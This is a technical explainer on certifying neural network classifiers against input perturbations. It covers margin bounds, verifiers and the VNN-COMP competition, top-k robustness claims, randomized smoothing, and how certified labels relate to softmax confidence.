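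The one-neuron network from the start, with h = max(0, x − 0.7), z_1 = 0.5 and z_2 = 2h, shows the steps. On the perturbation set from 0.6 to 0.9, the input to the ReLU runs from −0.1 to 0.2. The margin is 0.5 − 2h. Since h has a negative coefficient, a lower bound on the margin needs an upper bound on h. The straight line through the two ends of the ReLU's curve provides one:

h ≤ (2/3)(x − 0.6)

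Substituting it gives a margin of at least 1.3 − (4/3)x. This bound is lowest at x = 0.9, where it equals 0.1, so the label is safe. This proof needs no split into cases, unlike the earlier one for this network.

For a general network the result has the form Ax + c, with one coefficient in A per input value. Over the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x_0, its minimum is

Ax_0 + c − ε(|A_1| + |A_2| + …)

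A positive result certifies the pair. After any other result, α,β-CROWN goes on to adjust the lines and split neurons into cases.

Folding also matters here because, without it, a neuron with a positive weight in both logits would need its lower line for z_y and its upper line for z_j. After the subtraction, the neuron has a single coefficient, whose sign determines which line to use.

Song and colleagues' system lets the owner of a model and the owner of an image compute a margin bound together without revealing the model or the image. The competitor enters only through one row of C, so the image's owner can supply that row in encrypted shares, and the model's owner does not learn which two classes the query compares. Song and colleagues report running times from 0.1 to 200 seconds, depending on the model's size and the connection. They also warn that numerical errors that are harmless in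 an ordinary prediction can build up in the backward pass and reverse the sign of a bound near zero.

A verifier needs one row for each competing class, so the number of rows is one less than the number of classes. In the 2026 competition, the networks that screen sentences for chatbots have two classes and need one row. The networks for German traffic signs have 43 classes and need 42 rows, and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks need 99 and 199. The bounds on the hidden neurons do not depend on the competitor, so a verifier can compute them once for all rows and process the rows together as a matrix. Bounds that take little compute usually settle the pairs with large margins, so case splitting is mostly needed for close competitors. The verifier cannot certify the label if even one pair remains unresolved.

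### Exact optimization, extra layers and Lipschitz constants

Mixed-integer programming can compute m_j exactly by encoding each ReLU with a binary variable. Troxell and colleagues use it instead to find how far the input must move before class k ties with or overtakes class y. They solve one program for each competing class and take the smallest distance, which is the network's exact robustness radius at that input. In the one-neuron network, class 2 ties with class y at x = 0.95, so the radius around x_0 = 0.75 is 0.2. The network is robust at x_0 for any smaller ε, but this becomes harder to certify as ε approaches 0.2.

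With this method, K classes require K − 1 programs, each of which can take exponential time to solve. A single program can instead cover all the competitors. It adds a switch s_j for each competitor j, the constraint z_j ≥ z_y − M(1 − s_j) for a large constant M, and the requirement that at least one s_j equal 1. The solver then has to search over competitors as well as neurons.

Another approach turns the whole claim into one number. The smaller of two margins a and b is

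min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b)

which is a ReLU network in itself. By chaining K − 2 such steps, a developer can append layers that output the smallest margin, and the verifier then only has to decide whether one output is positive. For the three-class example the appended formula is 1 − max(0, 1.5 − 3h), which correctly gives −0.5 at h = 0. Afzal and colleagues recommend appended layers for complicated claims, because many verifiers work best with a plain list of alternatives or a plain list of requirements. The label claim is already of that kind. Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, merges the network and the specification into a single model in a similar way.

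The extra layers can make the bounds looser. Suppose interval bounds place both margins, a and b, between 1 and 3. Checked separately, both are positive. But in the formula above, a − b could be as high as 2, so interval arithmetic only shows that the minimum is at least 1 − 2 = −1. Baharlouei and colleagues measured a similar effect in their classifiers with abstain classes, comparing a two-layer network that had several abstain classes with an equivalent three-layer network that merged them into one. On 400 test points, interval bounds failed for 13 with the two-layer network and for 21 with the three-layer network.

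Certifiers like the one Murray studied avoid analysing the perturbation set around each image by relying on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. Suppose that no output of the last hidden layer can change by more than L times the largest change to the input. Troxell and colleagues show that the margin of y over j then stays positive if

z_y(x_0) − z_j(x_0) > ‖W_y − W_j‖₁ L ε

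where ‖W_y − W_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows of weights. The condition must hold for every competitor.

Here too, bounding the difference z_y − z_j directly gives a tighter result than bounding each logit separately. If the weights are (2, 1) for y and (1.5, 1) for j, the rows differ by 0.5 in total, so a margin of 1 stays positive as long as each hidden output changes by less than 2. Separate bounds allow z_y to fall by 3 and z_j to rise by 2.5 for each unit of change, so they guarantee the same margin only for changes below 1/5.5, or about 0.18. Troxell and colleagues use the simpler separate bounds for some of their networks with attention layers, assuming that both logits move by the maximum amount in opposite directions.

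The differences between rows of weights depend only on the network, so they can be computed once and reused for every image. Certifying an image then takes one ordinary prediction and K − 1 comparisons, by far the least computation of any approach for large K. The weakness is that L has to hold for all inputs, so it may greatly overstate how fast the network changes near a particular image. The approach works best for networks whose training or design keeps L small.

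### How a label claim is written down

Verifiers need a common file format if researchers are to compare them. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls VNN-LIB the de facto standard for stating properties. A separate file in the ONNX format contains the network. If h is the input of the three-class example, its label claim looks like this in version 1.0 of VNN-LIB:

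```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (or
  (and (>= Y_2 Y_0))
  (and (>= Y_1 Y_0))))
```

Numbering starts at 0, so Y_0 is the logit of class 1. The file describes a counterexample, an input between 0 and 1 for which class 2 or class 3 scores at least as high as class 1. Each alternative is a list of conditions joined by "and", though each list here has only one condition. The correct answer is "sat" (satisfiable), with X_0 = 0 as a counterexample. If the lower limit on X_0 were 0.2, the correct answer would be "unsat", meaning that no counterexample exists and the label is certified.

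Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no precisely defined syntax, and Ladner and colleagues report that tools accepted slightly different variants of it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives the format a formal grammar, defines mathematically what each query means, and adds support for hidden layers and for properties that involve several networks. A label claim needs none of these additions, since it only compares outputs of one network. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both versions, and tools used the older one when they did not recognize a construct in the newer one.

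*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams, and the competition grew to eleven in 2026. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. When tools disagree, any tool that reports a counterexample must supply it, and the organizers run the network on that input.

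This check is delicate when the margin is close to zero. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a label safe while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026 the input must lie exactly within the perturbation set. If the outputs then meet the specification only to within 0.0001, the organizers do not penalize the tool, but they no longer count its answer as evidence against a tool that reported "unsat". In the one-neuron network with ε = 0.19998, just below the exact radius of 0.2, the smallest margin is 0.00004, so the label is safe, but the input x = 0.94998 would pass as a counterexample within the tolerance.

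### How reliably current verifiers decide margins

Most benchmarks have no known answers, so an instance that every verifier declares safe might still have a counterexample they all missed. To address this, Troxell and colleagues ran five leading verifiers on 225 instances built to be robust, with a limit of 600 seconds per instance.

| Verifier | Certified | False counterexample | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
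|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The verifiers gave a wrong answer in 8 of 1,125 runs, or 0.7 percent, and failed to answer far more often. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to numerical tolerances, for example on instances where ε was 0.999 times the exact radius. Those instances' labels also deserve some caution, because the exact radius comes from an optimization program with its own tolerance. For another 22 instances, whose networks use polynomials, the label depends on a numerical search from 50 starting points that found no crossing of the decision boundary, which does not prove that none exists.

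All five tools certified all 50 networks whose layers shrink every perturbation. Each certified only 31 to 36 of the 46 networks with paired neurons, where separate bounds lose the dependence between the two outputs. In another design, the inputs to two neurons always add up to the same positive number, so the neurons can never both be inactive, but bounds that treat them independently include that case. PyRAT certified all 14 instances of this design, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

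Instances that are all robust can expose only false counterexamples, which a user can detect by running the network. A false certificate is more dangerous because there is no single input to check. When Troxell and colleagues tested instances that were not robust, they found a source of false certificates in one verifier, which they do not name. A preliminary step checked the alternatives in the disjunction one after another and returned the answer for the last. On the VNN-LIB file above, this step would falsely return "unsat" because the condition for class 2 comes last and is unsatisfiable, even though the condition for class 3 is satisfiable. The verifier should return "sat" as soon as one alternative is satisfiable, "unsat" only after refuting all of them, and "unknown" otherwise. The developers have since corrected the error.

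The 2026 competition included two benchmarks that can reveal false certificates. SAT ReLU consists of networks that encode 100 logic puzzles with known answers. Half of the puzzles have a solution, which a verifier should find. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find.

### Searching for counterexamples with margins

Many verifiers search for a counterexample before attempting a proof. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases a loss, then returns it to the perturbation set if it has left. One benchmark in the competition contains only images for which 1,000 such searches of 100 steps each found no counterexample.

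An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy (−ln p_y), the loss that networks are usually trained to minimize, does not always move the input closer to a change of label. Suppose the original class is class 1, and one perturbed input gives the logits (1, 0.9, 0.9) while another gives (1, 1.1, −3). The cross-entropy is about 1.03 for the first input and 0.75 for the second, yet only the second is a counterexample. Raising several competing logits at once increases cross-entropy, but a change of label requires only one of them to exceed the logit of y.

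Large logits can also make an attack on the cross-entropy loss fail. The loss's gradient with respect to the logits is p_y − 1 for the class y and p_j for each competitor. If y's logit leads by 20, the competitors' probabilities are around 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the computed p_y rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The entry for y is then zero, so the attack's direction no longer includes a term that lowers z_y. Once the lead exceeds about 104, the competitors' probabilities also round to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by 100 can cause this without changing any predicted label, which makes a vulnerable network look robust.

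A loss based on the margin, z_j − z_y, avoids softmax and its rounding. Its gradient with respect to the logits is +1 for j and −1 for y, however large the lead, and the search has succeeded as soon as the loss becomes positive. AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, includes a loss of this type. That loss divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't affect the search.

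## How does the same rewriting handle top-k predictions?

Many systems return several labels for one input. For example, an image search may list the five most likely species for a photograph of a bird. Researchers often score classifiers with many classes by top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the five classes with the highest logits. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so logits and probabilities give the same top-k set, meaning the k classes with the highest values.

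A certificate for top-k predictions can guarantee several different things, and papers call more than one of them "top-k robustness". In the table below, class 1 has the highest logit at the original input x_0, class 2 has the second highest, and so on.

| Claim | Condition at every input in the perturbation set | Margins for K = 10, k = 2 | Margins for K = 1000, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set: the top-k set stays the same | z_i > z_j for every i ≤ k and every j > k | 16 | 4,975 |
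| Order: ranks 1 to k stay the same | z_1 > z_2 > … > z_k, and z_k > z_j for every j > k | 9 | 999 |
| Membership: a given class y stays in the top k | z_j ≥ z_y for at most k − 1 competitors j | 9, counted jointly | 999, counted jointly |
| Relaxed: the set claim holds for some size up to k | the set condition for one fixed size r ≤ k | 17 | 4,985 |

Each of the four conditions only compares logits at the same input, so none of them needs softmax. A system that lists classes until their probabilities add up to 0.9 does need it. The logits (4, 0, −1) and (1, 0, −1) have the same order, but the leading class has a probability of 0.98 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, so the system lists one class for the first input and two for the second.

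### The same set or the same order

For the set claim, each of the k classes in the set must score above each of the K − k classes outside it, which gives k(K − k) margins. When k = 1, these are the K − 1 margins of the label claim. A counterexample is an input where some class outside the set scores at least as high as some class in it. Because every margin must be positive, a verifier can minimize each one separately without losing precision, as it does for a label.

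The order claim needs k − 1 margins for the chain from first place to k-th place, and K − k more to keep the k-th class above the outsiders, for a total of K − 1 whatever k is. It is stronger than the set claim despite having fewer margins, because the chain implies the missing inequalities. If class 1 scores above class 2, and class 2 above class 7, then class 1 also scores above class 7. This shortcut doesn't work for the set claim, because any member of the set could be the lowest-scoring one.

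As with a single label, the pairs of classes with the closest logits are the hardest to certify. For top-k predictions, these usually pair a class just inside the top k with one just outside it. A classifier with 1,000 classes may give one class a much higher logit than the rest and still give almost equal logits to the classes ranked fifth and sixth.

### One label among the k highest

Cheng and colleagues used an early form of the membership claim in 2017, when they computed the largest harmless perturbation for a whole network. They counted a perturbation as harmless to class m if at most k − 1 other classes had a probability at least as high as m's, and they used k = 2 in their experiments.

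A counterexample to the membership claim is an input at which k competitors all score at least as high as y. The search can be written as a list of alternatives, one for each group of k competitors. The list has 36 entries for K = 10 and k = 2, but about 8.2 × 10¹² for K = 1000 and k = 5, which is too many to write down.

Checking the competitors one at a time avoids this list but loses precision. Suppose that a value h in the network ranges from −1 to 1 on the perturbation set, and that the three logits are

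z_y = 0, z_a = h − 0.5, z_b = −h − 0.5

Class a overtakes y when h is above 0.5, and class b overtakes y when h is below −0.5. No single h meets both conditions, so y is always in the top 2. A verifier that uses only the smallest margin of y over each class, which is −0.5 in both cases, cannot rule out y falling to third place. The two minimums occur at opposite ends of the range of h, and the verifier doesn't use that information.

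The other three claims are false in this example for k = 2. If h is 0.1 at the original input, the top-2 set there is {y, a}. It becomes {y, b} when h is negative, and the predicted label changes from y to a when h rises above 0.5.

Some certifiers accept the loss of precision. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a rule that two earlier tools, PatchGuard and CBN, use against attacks that alter one region, or patch, of an image. For every position of the patch, the tools compute a lower bound on the score of y and an upper bound on the score of each competitor. They certify that y stays in the top k if fewer than k of the upper bounds reach the lower bound. The rule never certifies a false claim, but it fails to certify the example above because both upper bounds are 0.5 and the lower bound is 0, so it counts two possible overtakers.

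Adding the margins gives a proof in this case:

(z_y − z_a) + (z_y − z_b) = 1 for every h

If y's margins over two competitors always have a positive sum, at least one of those competitors is always below y. The sum is a single row (2, −1, −1) of the specification matrix, so an ordinary verifier can bound it. For any k, y stays in the top k if its margins over every group of k competitors have a positive sum throughout the perturbation set. This test can fail even when y is always in the top k, because one very negative margin can outweigh the others. It also needs a row for every group, though simple bounds may first rule out most competitors. For top-5, if only eight of the 999 competitors can score as high as y, 56 groups remain.

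Cheng and colleagues avoid listing the groups by using a constraint on the number of switches that equal 1. Their program has the same switches as the single program that covers all competitors of a label claim, but it requires at least k of them to equal 1 instead of at least one. The solver therefore has to find a single input at which at least k competitors reach y's logit. For 1,000 classes, this takes 999 switches instead of a list of trillions of groups.

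Such programs run much faster when the constants M in their constraints are small. Cheng and colleagues obtained smaller constants for the hidden neurons by analysing several layers together, and they told the solver to branch on the early layers first. For one digit image and a network with 200 hidden neurons, the solver proved the claim in 65.5 seconds with these measures, but had not finished after an hour without them.

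### Why a stable top-2 set is not a weaker demand

Using the membership claim requires choosing y. A researcher with a labelled test image can choose the true class, but a deployed system does not know it. Leino and Fredrikson (2021) argue in *Relaxing Local Robustness* that the predicted class is a poor substitute, because a top-k prediction is meant to allow for any of the k classes being correct. Requiring all k classes to stay in the top k leaves no room for another class, which gives the set claim.

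Leino and Fredrikson then show that a stable top-k set is not a weaker requirement than a stable label. Accuracy gets easier as k grows, since a correct label ranked first is also in the top two, but stability does not necessarily get easier. Suppose the logits are (5, 2, 1.8) and each can move by up to 0.5. Class 1 stays first, so the label is stable, but class 3 can overtake class 2 and change the top-2 set. With logits (2, 1.9, 0) and the same limits, the top-2 set is stable but the label can change.

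Their solution, relaxed top-K robustness, is the relaxed claim in the table. Their K is the largest permitted set size, not the number of classes. An input qualifies if the set claim holds for at least one size up to K. Size 1 is the label claim, so every input with a label certificate qualifies. With ten classes and K = 2, size 1 needs 9 margins and size 2 needs 16, but they share 8, so there are 17 distinct margins.

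The size of the top-k set must be the same across the whole perturbation set. Leino and Fredrikson's formal definition, read literally, allows a different size for each perturbed input, but their explanation and proof use one fixed size, which is a stronger requirement. Suppose one perturbation swaps the classes in first and second place, and another swaps those in second and third place. The first swap leaves the top-2 set unchanged and the second leaves the predicted label unchanged, so some size works at each input. But neither size works at both, so the system can't report any set of one or two classes as stable.

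### Building the certificate into the network

Leino and Fredrikson certify the relaxed claim with Lipschitz constants for the differences between logits. Let L_ij be a limit on how fast z_i − z_j can change with the input. For each permitted size r, they compute

m_r = the smallest value of z_i − z_j − ε L_ij over all members i and outsiders j of the top-r set

If m_r is positive, no class outside the top r can overtake a class inside it within distance ε, so the top-r set does not change. This holds for at least one permitted r when m, the largest of the m_r, is positive. The network has an added output that means "reject", with logit z_1 − m, where z_1 is the highest ordinary logit. This output wins when m is negative.

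For example, suppose the logits are (3, 2.8, 1) and ε L_ij is 0.5 for every pair. Then m_1 = 3 − 2.8 − 0.5 = −0.3 and m_2 = 2.8 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.3. A network that issues only label certificates gives "reject" a logit of 3.3 and abstains. If the limit is 2, m is 1.3 and the "reject" logit is 1.7, so the network can report classes 1 and 2 as a stable pair.

Because "reject" is an ordinary output, we can train the network to avoid it. The training loss uses softmax, but the certificate uses only the logits and the Lipschitz constants. Leino and Fredrikson estimate these constants by multiplying together an upper limit for each layer, so the estimates may be too large and cause unnecessary rejections.

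They tested the method on the image datasets EuroSAT (satellite images in ten land-use classes), CIFAR-100 (everyday objects and animals in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), using a Euclidean (ℓ2) radius of 0.141. Certified accuracy is the share of images whose correct label lies in a certified set. If several set sizes are stable, the largest counts.

| Dataset | Guarantee | Certified accuracy | Rejected |
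|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Label only | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | Relaxed, up to 3 classes | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Label only | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed, up to 5 classes | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Label only | 22.4% | 63.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Relaxed, up to 5 classes | 27.7% | 44.7% |

Part of the gain comes from the easier criterion, since a set of three classes contains the correct one more often than a single guess. Leino and Fredrikson also see some evidence that the relaxed objective helps training itself. On CIFAR-100, the relaxed network gave a full label certificate to 5 percent of the images that the standard network rejected. This is modest evidence, because any two networks trained differently would disagree on some images.

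The EuroSAT images show why a label certificate can be the wrong goal. Each image has one label, but a picture labelled "highway" may show a road through farmland or over a river. The standard network rejected 39 percent of the highway images. The relaxed network certified 72 percent of those rejected images, often with sets such as "highway" and "annual crop". An attacker might still choose which of the two comes first, but could not replace either with an unrelated class such as "forest".

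### Choosing which confusions to allow

The relaxed claim accepts any stable set, including one that combines unrelated classes. Affinity robustness, which Leino and Fredrikson also introduce, lets the user list the groups of classes that may appear together. An input qualifies if its top-r set is stable for some r and lies within one of these groups. The calculation is the same, except that m now covers only the sizes whose set fits in a group.

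On EuroSAT, allowing each class to appear with "highway" and "river" raised certified accuracy from 74.9 to 79.8 percent. Also allowing the two crop classes to appear together raised it to 81.9 percent. These few plausible confusions therefore account for almost half of the gain from the unrestricted relaxed claim.

CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 superclasses of five related classes each. Although the relaxed network was trained without them, its predictions stayed within one superclass for 78 percent of the images it certified. Rejecting the other 22 percent would raise its rejection rate from 56.2 to about 66 percent. A network trained for the superclasses rejected only 59.9 percent, so including them in training helped.

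Leino and Fredrikson also applied affinity robustness to the aircraft system ACAS Xu, where a small perturbation should change the turn advisory by at most one step, for example from "left" to "hard left". They report that an earlier search-based method averaged 7.6 hours per certified input and reached its 12-hour limit on 16 percent of inputs. Their network rejected 19.5 percent of inputs but could check a whole batch in milliseconds. The comparison is loose because they trained their own network for certification, using synthetic data labelled by a public ACAS Xu network, and because the earlier work measured safe radii instead of using a fixed radius.

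Affinity robustness is also stricter than keeping the predicted label within an allowed group. In the earlier example, one perturbation swaps first and second place, and the other swaps second and third. If the allowed group contains the original first and second classes, the predicted label never leaves it, even though neither the top-1 nor the top-2 set is stable. A verifier can check this weaker property directly. For each class j outside the group, it searches for an input where z_j is at least as high as every logit in the group. As with the abstain class, minimizing the margins separately may fail, because j only has to stay below one member of the group at each input.

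### What general verifiers achieve

Instead of building the certificate into the network, Afzal and colleagues give top-k claims to general verifiers. They write a counterexample to the set claim as

z_i > z_j for some class i outside the original top-k set and some class j inside it

This gives k(K − k) alternatives. Their printed formula also allows i to be in the set, but their count and proof assume that i is outside it. This restriction is necessary because otherwise, with k = 2, the original input would count as a counterexample, since its first class scores above its second.

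In one of their examples, a handwritten 7, the network's two highest classes are 7 and 9. A perturbation of up to 13/255 can change the label to 9, so the label can't be certified at that radius. The top-2 set stays {7, 9} under every perturbation of that size, and the image passes verification for that set.

A counterexample to Afzal and colleagues' version of the relaxed claim has to break every permitted size at the same input. The condition therefore combines several requirements, each of which can be met in any of several ways, and they encode it in appended layers. Their formula follows the literal definition, which lets the size vary between inputs, so a "safe" result does not guarantee one stable set. The stronger version, which does require one stable set, is simpler to check. A verifier can run a separate set query for each size and accept the input if any of them succeeds.

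They ran α,β-CROWN with k = 2 on 90 benchmarks for digits and 305 for CIFAR-10. On the digits, it found counterexamples to the label claim in 20 percent of cases, to the set claim in 23.4 percent, and to the relaxed claim in 10 percent. The higher rate for the set claim fits Leino and Fredrikson's point that requiring a stable top-2 set is not a weaker demand than requiring a stable label.

On CIFAR-10, relaxing the claim mainly affected running time. The verifier timed out on 13.44 percent of queries for the label claim and 41.32 percent for the relaxed claim. It proved the label claim in 72.13 percent of cases and the relaxed claim in 51.48 percent, even though every input that satisfies the label claim also satisfies the relaxed one. So at least a fifth of the benchmarks satisfied the relaxed claim without the verifier proving it in time, and trying the label claim first would have settled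 those cases.

Afzal and colleagues excluded their traffic-sign benchmarks from the top-k tests. The networks gave every original image a confidence of 100 percent and all other classes 0 percent, so no class appeared to rank second. Exact softmax never returns zero, so these values must come from rounding. The logits may still have a clear order, in which case the top-2 set exists and a verifier can check it.

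### Statistical certificates for large networks

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify the membership claim without analysing the network's layers. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and records which label the network predicts each time. Let p_i be the probability that the network predicts class i under this noise. The smoothed classifier returns the k classes with the largest p_i. These probabilities come from counting predicted labels, so they are not softmax outputs. As *Position* notes, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

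The noise limits how quickly the p_i can change as the input moves. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the input moves by a Euclidean distance R, p_y cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_y) − R/σ), and the total probability P of any group of competitors cannot rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) + R/σ). In a group of t competitors, at least one has a probability no greater than 1/t of the group's total.

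Jia and colleagues combine these limits. They take the k strongest competitors and, for each t from 1 to k, let P_t be the total probability of the t weakest among them. The certified radius R is the solution of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_y) − R/σ) = the minimum over t of Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_t) + R/σ) / t

Suppose σ is 0.5, p_y is 0.4, and two competitors have probability 0.3 each. The certified radius for first place is about 0.068. Considering each competitor separately gives the same radius for the top 2, since both have the same probability. But y falls to third place only if both competitors overtake it, and their combined probability must be split between them. Accounting for this with t = 2 raises the radius to about 0.089, the distance at which all three classes could have a probability of one third. This resembles the earlier sum-of-margins example, in which the two competitors could not both overtake y.

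Jia and colleagues also prove that, if the probability bounds meet certain conditions, no larger radius is possible for Gaussian noise without further assumptions about the network. They estimate the probabilities from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, so each certificate holds with at least 99.9 percent probability, whereas a proof from logit margins involves no sampling error.

In return, the method works on networks of any design and scales to ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, Jia and colleagues report certified top-1, top-3 and top-5 accuracies of 46.6, 57.8 and 62.8 percent on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the top-1, top-2 and top-3 figures are 45.2, 58.8 and 67.2 percent. These figures use the true label as y, which Leino and Fredrikson criticize because the true label is unavailable in deployment. They point out that one can certify the set claim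 by taking the smallest radius over all k predicted classes instead.

Jia and colleagues left certificates for other distance measures and for the order of the top k to future work. Leino and Fredrikson have since provided certificates that need neither sampling nor the true label, and Afzal and colleagues have enabled general verifiers to check top-k claims for ℓ∞ perturbations. Other researchers have extended the membership claim to patch attacks. These later results do not show whether the 62.8 percent figure has improved, because they use different datasets, perturbation sets or claims.

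## What does a certified label say about confidence?

A label certificate guarantees only that the confidence of the certified class y stays above 1/K throughout the perturbation set, where K is the number of classes. The certified margins are positive, so y has a higher logit than every other class at every input in the set, and therefore a higher probability. The K probabilities add up to 1, so their average is 1/K, and the probability of y must be above that average. The guaranteed confidence is above 50 percent for two classes, above 10 percent for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and above 0.1 percent for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

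A certificate for a stable top-k set gives a similar guarantee for the set. Every member is more probable than every outsider, so the k members together have a probability above k/K, or 0.5 percent for five classes out of 1,000. A certificate that one class stays among the top k guarantees no minimum probability for that class when k is 2 or more. With the logits (0, 20, −1), the first class is in the top 2, but its probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

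### Temperature moves the confidence and leaves the certificate alone

A label certificate remains valid at any temperature T, but the confidence can change a great deal. With two classes and a margin of 2, it is

1 / (1 + exp(−2/T))

which is 0.55 at T = 10, 0.88 at T = 1, and within about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of 1 at T = 0.1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the two limits for any number of classes. As T approaches 0, the predicted class takes all the probability, and as T grows without limit, every class approaches 1/K.

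These limits also prove that a label certificate cannot guarantee any confidence c greater than 1/K. Let M be a certified network's largest margin anywhere in the perturbation set. Dividing the logits by T makes the largest margin M/T, so the confidence is at most 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−M/T)). This bound approaches 1/K as T grows, so a large enough T pushes the confidence below c at every input in the set, and the certificate remains valid. For ten classes and margins of up to 20, T = 25 keeps the confidence below 0.20. A small enough T brings the confidence as close to 1 as one likes, so the certificate doesn't imply an upper limit below 1 either.

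*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out that a user who receives only the probabilities can still rescale them, by dividing the probabilities' logarithms by T instead of the logits. The result is the same because the logarithms have the same margins as the logits.

The scale of the logits is also partly a free choice during training. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) studies 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output changes no faster than their input. For two classes, such a network can have a single output f whose sign gives the class. The paper's loss multiplies f by a number τ before applying the sigmoid, so τ sets the scale of the logit. If f = 0.5 at some input, the certified radius is 0.5 for any τ, because the sign cannot change within that distance. But the confidence is sigmoid(0.5) = 0.62 for τ = 1 and sigmoid(5) = 0.993 for τ = 10.

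### What the smallest margin adds

If the temperature is fixed, the size of the margins does limit the confidence. Dividing the numerator and denominator of softmax by exp(z_y) gives

p_y = 1 / (1 + the sum over all j ≠ y of exp(−(z_y − z_j)))

Let m be the smallest margin at this input. The sum has K − 1 terms, each no greater than exp(−m), and the closest competitor's term equals exp(−m). The sum therefore lies between exp(−m) and (K − 1) exp(−m), so

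1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−m)) ≤ p_y ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

The confidence equals the lower end when all the competitors tie, and it approaches the upper end when all but one of them fall far behind. With two classes the ends coincide and the margin determines the confidence. With more classes the lower end drops quickly, while the upper end stays the same:

| Classes | Confidence at m = 2 | Smallest margin that guarantees 90% |
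|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 0.45 to 0.88 | 4.39 |
| 100 | 0.07 to 0.88 | 6.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 to 0.88 | 9.10 |

The last column comes from solving the lower bound for m. To guarantee a confidence c, the smallest margin must be at least

ln(K − 1) + ln(c / (1 − c))

At another temperature, the required margin is T times as large.

Afzal and colleagues prove both bounds of the range and use them to replace a condition on confidence with conditions on logits. For ten classes and a threshold of 90 percent, the confidence is below the threshold if the smallest margin is below 2.20, and above it if the smallest margin is above 4.39. Between these values, the confidence can be on either side of the threshold. At m = 3, for example, it can be anywhere from 69 to 95 percent.

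The same range holds for the lowest confidence on a perturbation set if m is the exact smallest margin there. Every margin in the set is at least m, so the confidence at every input is at least the lower end of the range. At an input where some margin equals m, the confidence is at most the upper end, so the lowest confidence in the set is too. In the earlier one-neuron network, the smallest margin on the interval from 0.6 to 0.9 is 0.1. With two classes, the lowest confidence is exactly sigmoid(0.1), about 0.525, compared with 0.60 at x_0 = 0.75.

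An incomplete verifier usually provides only a lower bound on the smallest margin. Substituting that bound for m still gives a valid lower limit on the confidence, but the upper limit on the lowest confidence no longer holds, because the true smallest margin may be larger. A search for counterexamples provides a valid upper limit, since the lowest confidence in the set cannot exceed the confidence of any input the search finds there, even one with the right label.

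The input with the smallest margin need not be the one with the lowest confidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) compares two inputs with the logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). The first has the higher confidence at T = 1, 0.576 against 0.512, but the second has the higher confidence at T = 3, 0.428 against 0.411. The first input leads both competitors by 1, while the second leads them by 0.1 and 3. At a low temperature, the closest competitor dominates the sum of exponentials, so the first input has higher confidence because its smallest margin is larger. At a high temperature, each exponential is close to 1 minus the margin divided by T, so the sum of the margins matters most, and this is larger for the second input, 3.1 against 2. If both inputs belonged to one perturbation set, which of them had the lower confidence would depend on T, although the second would always have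 the smaller margin.

If the probability of y is above 1/2 at every input in the set, every margin is positive and the label is certified. The predicted label also stays the same throughout a ball if the most probable class, whichever it is, has probability above 1/2 at every point. This is because a ReLU network's outputs change continuously, so on any path from one predicted class to another, two classes must at some point tie for the highest probability, and neither can then have more than 1/2. Athavale and colleagues use a related idea when they assume that confidence is relatively low at a decision boundary. The converse fails for three or more classes, because a label can be stable while its probability is well below 1/2.

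### A ship and a horse

Afzal and colleagues show two CIFAR-10 photographs that keep their labels under perturbations of up to 16/255, although the network can lose most of its confidence in those labels. The network labels the first photograph "ship" with 96.17 percent confidence. It gives an altered version within the permitted range the same label with 22.21 percent confidence. For the second photograph, its confidence in "horse" falls from 97.72 to 27.85 percent. Afzal and colleagues describe both photographs as robust by the standard criterion, so a verifier that checks only the label should accept them.

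The confidence figures put bounds on how much the logit margins changed. With ten classes, a confidence of 96.17 percent requires a smallest margin between 3.22 and 5.42, and a confidence of 22.21 percent requires a smallest margin of at most 0.94. The ship's smallest margin therefore shrank by at least 2.28 without reaching zero. The horse's smallest margin fell from at least 3.76 to at most 1.25.

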